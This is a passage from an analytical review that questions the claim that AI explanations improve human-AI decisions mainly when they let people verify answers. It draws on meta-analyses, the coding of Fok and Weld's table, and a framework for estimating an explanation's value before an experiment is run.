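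The three results in the middle row are starred in the original table. In each case, the person and the AI did better together than either did alone, but they also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. Two of the three come from Bansal and colleagues' experiments with reviews and LSAT questions.

The third comes from Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. About 700 people judged whether an AI had labelled photographs of birds or everyday objects correctly. Some saw only the label and the AI's confidence. Others also saw up to five similar images from the AI's training data, and in some versions matching patches were marked. In what the researchers call a human-AI team, a person judged only the photographs for which the AI's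 confidence was low, and the system accepted the AI's other answers automatically. The gain in team accuracy could therefore come partly from dividing the work well.

Before each photograph, participants also saw sample images of the category the AI had named: three images with a one-sentence description, or six images if the category was a bird species. People who got no explanation could still compare the photograph with these samples. That may be why the AI's answer and confidence were enough, so this result could be evidence for the verification claim rather than an exception to it.

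### Whether the coding was independent

In the table, the five explanations that enabled verification are also the only five that clearly produced complementary performance. The chance of picking exactly those five at random from the 29 results is 1 in 118,755. The match is not luck, but it may be partly circular. Fok and Weld did the coding themselves, give no written rule for it, and report no independent coders. A coder who knows that an explanation worked can easily find a way it helped people check the answer.

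Fok and Weld could have coded some of the explanations the other way. Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments about difficult multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions, and Fok and Weld coded these arguments as not enabling verification. Bowman and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, but their explanations were interactive, and Fok and Weld coded them as enabling verification. Being able to question an AI may well make its answers easier to check, but without a rule fixed in advance, a reader can't tell whether Fok and Weld based the code on the interaction or on the study's result.

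Heatmaps raise the same difficulty. A heatmap colours an image to show which areas most influenced the model, and the table lists heatmaps as not enabling verification. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), domain experts did real tasks from their work with an AI, with or without heatmaps. In a manufacturing task, the experts' median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate with the AI's prediction alone. This looks like a counterexample, although doing better than experts without heatmaps is not the same as complementary performance. Fok and Weld could reasonably answer that an inspector can look where a heatmap marks a suspected scratch and see whether the scratch exists. But a coder would then have to judge each task separately instead of going by the type of explanation.

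The column for complementary performance is also questionable. Feng and Boyd-Graber's first trivia experiment is one of the five successes, but its analysis compares players with different kinds of help and does not compare them with the AI playing alone. In the experiment by González and colleagues, another of the five, every participant saw the AI's answers, so no group answered unaided. Both experiments are evidence that some explanations are more useful than others, but neither measured everything that complementary performance requires.

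The table also leaves out the small study by Chen, Liao and colleagues in which similar past cases produced complementary performance. The study is weak evidence, but the table should include it. Fok and Weld cite it elsewhere in their paper, yet they call explanations that support verification the "sole exceptions" to the general failure.

### Few successes, on similar tasks

Even if every code in the table is right, five successes are not many, and all five tasks have definite answers that someone could look up or work out. These tasks differ from loan decisions and predictions of reoffending in that the available information settles the answer, people understand what a correct answer looks like, and people may be about as good at the task as the AI. Any of these differences could explain why the pairs did well.

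A better comparison keeps the task the same and changes only the explanation. The maze studies did this with drawn routes, and Si and colleagues did it with Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanations of them. People caught more wrong answers when the explanations were easier to check, and differences between tasks cannot account for that. These experiments are stronger evidence for the claim than the table is, but they too used puzzles and factual questions, so they do not show how many professional decisions could be checked as well.

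### Warnings that verify nothing

An explanation can improve decisions by giving a warning, even if it doesn't settle whether the answer is right. The mark outside the lung is one such warning. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a person re-solved the cases that had implausible explanations and raised the number of right answers from 800 to 818, achieving complementary performance without verifying any of the answers.

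Fok and Weld can reply that verification is a matter of degree, and that a warning is a weak form of it. But if anything that changes the probability of an error counts as verification, the claim amounts to little more than that explanations containing information about errors help people find errors. The claim is informative, but has exceptions, if verification means establishing whether an answer is right.

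Fok and Weld state a version between these two that experiments can test: the more easily an explanation lets people verify an answer, the more likely it is to produce complementary performance. Testing this requires a measure of verifiability that does not depend on how well the person and the AI perform together. The balanced measure by Zhu and colleagues is a start, provided that one group of people supplies the scores and another makes the decisions.

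Merely persuasive explanations have the effect this version predicts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's prediction alone with the same prediction plus different kinds of text. Participants relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. They also took much longer to decide when they saw the most persuasive kind of explanation. The breakdown by right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

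### What the meta-analyses found

In their meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Combining many experiments avoids relying on a few chosen examples. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

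Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Neither the AI's explanations nor showing its confidence made a significant difference, and the researchers suggest that the field should give less attention to both.

The result from Vaccaro and colleagues fits the claim that most explanations do not help, but it does not test whether verification is the reason, because they recorded whether there was an explanation, not whether people could use it to check the answer. If one explanation in six improved performance by half a standard deviation and the others did nothing, the average benefit would be only about 0.08 standard deviations.

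Vaccaro and colleagues' results also suggest another possible reason for the pattern in Fok and Weld's table. When people alone were better than the AI, people working with the AI outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues illustrates both results. On birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, some tasks in the table may have produced complementary performance because the people were skilled, regardless of the AI's explanations.

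In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) isolated the effect of explanations more directly by comparing people who saw only an AI's answer with people who also saw an explanation. Across studies with 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would be a gain of about one point.

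Even that may be too high, because studies with a high risk of bias reported larger benefits. The average benefit was 0.28 in those studies and 0.05 in studies with a low risk, and the 0.05 was not significantly different from zero. After Haag removed the high-risk studies, the overall benefit was 0.07, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

The type of explanation made no significant difference either. Haag compared feature-importance explanations with similar examples and with counterfactuals, which show what change to a case would have changed the AI's answer. These types did not include drawn routes or cited passages, so the analysis provides little evidence about explanations designed for checking. Haag suggests that explanations help when their form suits the thinking the task requires. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's claim, since a form that suits the task may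 make its answers easier to check.

### Learning over many cases

Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and accept that explanations may teach people about an AI over time. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, so they could have used explanations to learn when the AI was reliable. But most never found out whether its answers had been right.

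Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers to see whether this mattered. In only ten of them did any participants learn the correct answer after each case. The table shows how pairs with explanations compared with the better of the person and the AI:

| Explanations | Results | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
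|---|---|---|---|
| With the correct answer afterwards | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without it | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, learning the correct answer made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. For example, someone might discover that a fake-review detector is usually wrong when it highlights a hotel's name. They can then treat that highlight as a warning, which they couldn't do the first time they saw it.

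This is the most serious challenge to the premise that an explanation must bear on the case at hand, because the same explanation can come to bear on the case as people gain experience. But the evidence is still thin. The positive result rests on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways. Feedback is also hard to provide in many real decisions. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

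### Measuring usefulness before the experiment

The circularity in Fok and Weld's table arises because the same people judged what an explanation could do and knew what it had done. Guo and colleagues offer a way to estimate an explanation's potential before anyone uses it. As before, R(V) is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has information V. Let X be the features of a case, E the explanation, and H the decision a person makes with the AI's answer but no explanation. The framework has three quantities:

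- **Theoretical value** is R(X) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the payoff from making the same best choice in every case. This is the most that anyone could gain by using all the information in the case, with or without an explanation.
- **Human-complementary value** is R(X) − R(H), the part of the possible gain that people's decisions do not already capture. The explanation itself supplies R(H, E) − R(H) of this.
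- **Behavioural value** is the difference in average payoff between real people with the explanation and similar people without it.

Suppose inspectors classify 100 machine parts, 50 of them faulty, and a perfect inspection would always give the right answer. Calling every part sound would be right 50% of the time, so the theoretical value is 50 percentage points. With the AI's answers but no explanations, the inspectors correctly classify 35 of the faulty parts and 35 of the sound ones, an accuracy of 70%. This leaves a human-complementary value of 30 points.

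Explanation A marks exactly the parts that the inspectors would have called faulty anyway. Explanation B marks a crack on 20 of the faulty parts, 12 of which the inspectors would have missed, and never marks a sound part.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from the explanation alone, R(E) | 70% | 70% |
| Best accuracy from the explanation and the inspectors' decisions, R(H, E) | 70% | 82% |
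| Added by the explanation, R(H, E) − R(H) | 0 points | 12 points |

The two are equally informative alone, but only B gives the inspectors information they had missed. If an experiment finds that inspectors with B are right 76% of the time, B's behavioural value is 6 points, half of the 12 it offers directly. The gain could also be more than 12 points if the marks prompted inspectors to examine the parts more carefully, but it could not exceed 30.

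A researcher can calculate everything in the table from the explanations, the correct answers, and the decisions people made without seeing explanations. The researcher can therefore record the prediction before any participant sees an explanation.

### What the framework found

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments. When people judged hotel reviews without explanations, their decisions captured about a fifth of the theoretical value. Highlighted words and similar examples supplied 26% to 39% of what people were missing. The examples improved accuracy by 8 percentage points, slightly less than the highlights did.

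The effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1 on the book and beer reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, where most explanations could add almost nothing. The calculation would therefore have predicted which of the two experiments was more likely to show a benefit. However, it was done after the results were known, and two experiments are too few to show how reliable the method is. The calculation also does not explain the gain from random highlights on hotel reviews.

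Two further demonstrations used no human participants. One concerned whether to biopsy patients with possible heart problems, based on chest X-rays. An ideal decision-maker could improve the average payoff by about 0.12, a quarter of what making the same choice for every patient would earn. But four common types of explanation added little to the doctors' decisions. Guo and colleagues inferred those decisions from radiology reports using a set of rules.

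The other was an audit of two language models, one trained on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. The explanations listed up to five features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that the researchers had described in words. A third language model, standing in for a human auditor, judged whether the model it was examining was trained on toxic comments. The information in the explanations stopped increasing after three features, but the judge's accuracy kept rising, from no gain with one feature to a gain of 4 points with five, though it was still far from using all the information it had.

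The framework could undervalue explanations that let a person check the answer, which matters for testing Fok and Weld's claim. Two reviews or images are almost never identical, so Guo and colleagues estimate the values by sorting similar cases and explanations into groups. A maze route that crosses one wall looks almost the same as a route that crosses none. If both ended up in one group, the calculation would leave out the difference that lets a person check the answer. To avoid this, a researcher would have to record separately whether each explanation passes the relevant check.

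Behavioural value compares people with and without explanations, whereas complementary performance compares the human-AI pair with whichever member performs better alone. Highlights on hotel reviews can therefore have a positive behavioural value, as they do, even though Fok and Weld count that experiment as a failure because the pair did not beat the AI.

An experiment could test the claim by using one set of questions with several kinds of explanation, such as a cited passage, a persuasive argument, highlighted words and random highlights. Raters who did not know the results would score how well each explanation let them check the answers, and the researchers would publish their predictions in advance. They would then randomly assign new participants to see one kind of explanation, to see only the AI's answer and confidence, or to work alone. They could also vary the feedback participants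 receive, to separate the effect of checking an answer from the effect of learning about the AI. The results would support the claim if the explanations with the highest scores produced the largest gains over both the person alone and the AI alone. They would count against it if explanations that nobody could use to check an answer did just as well without feedback.
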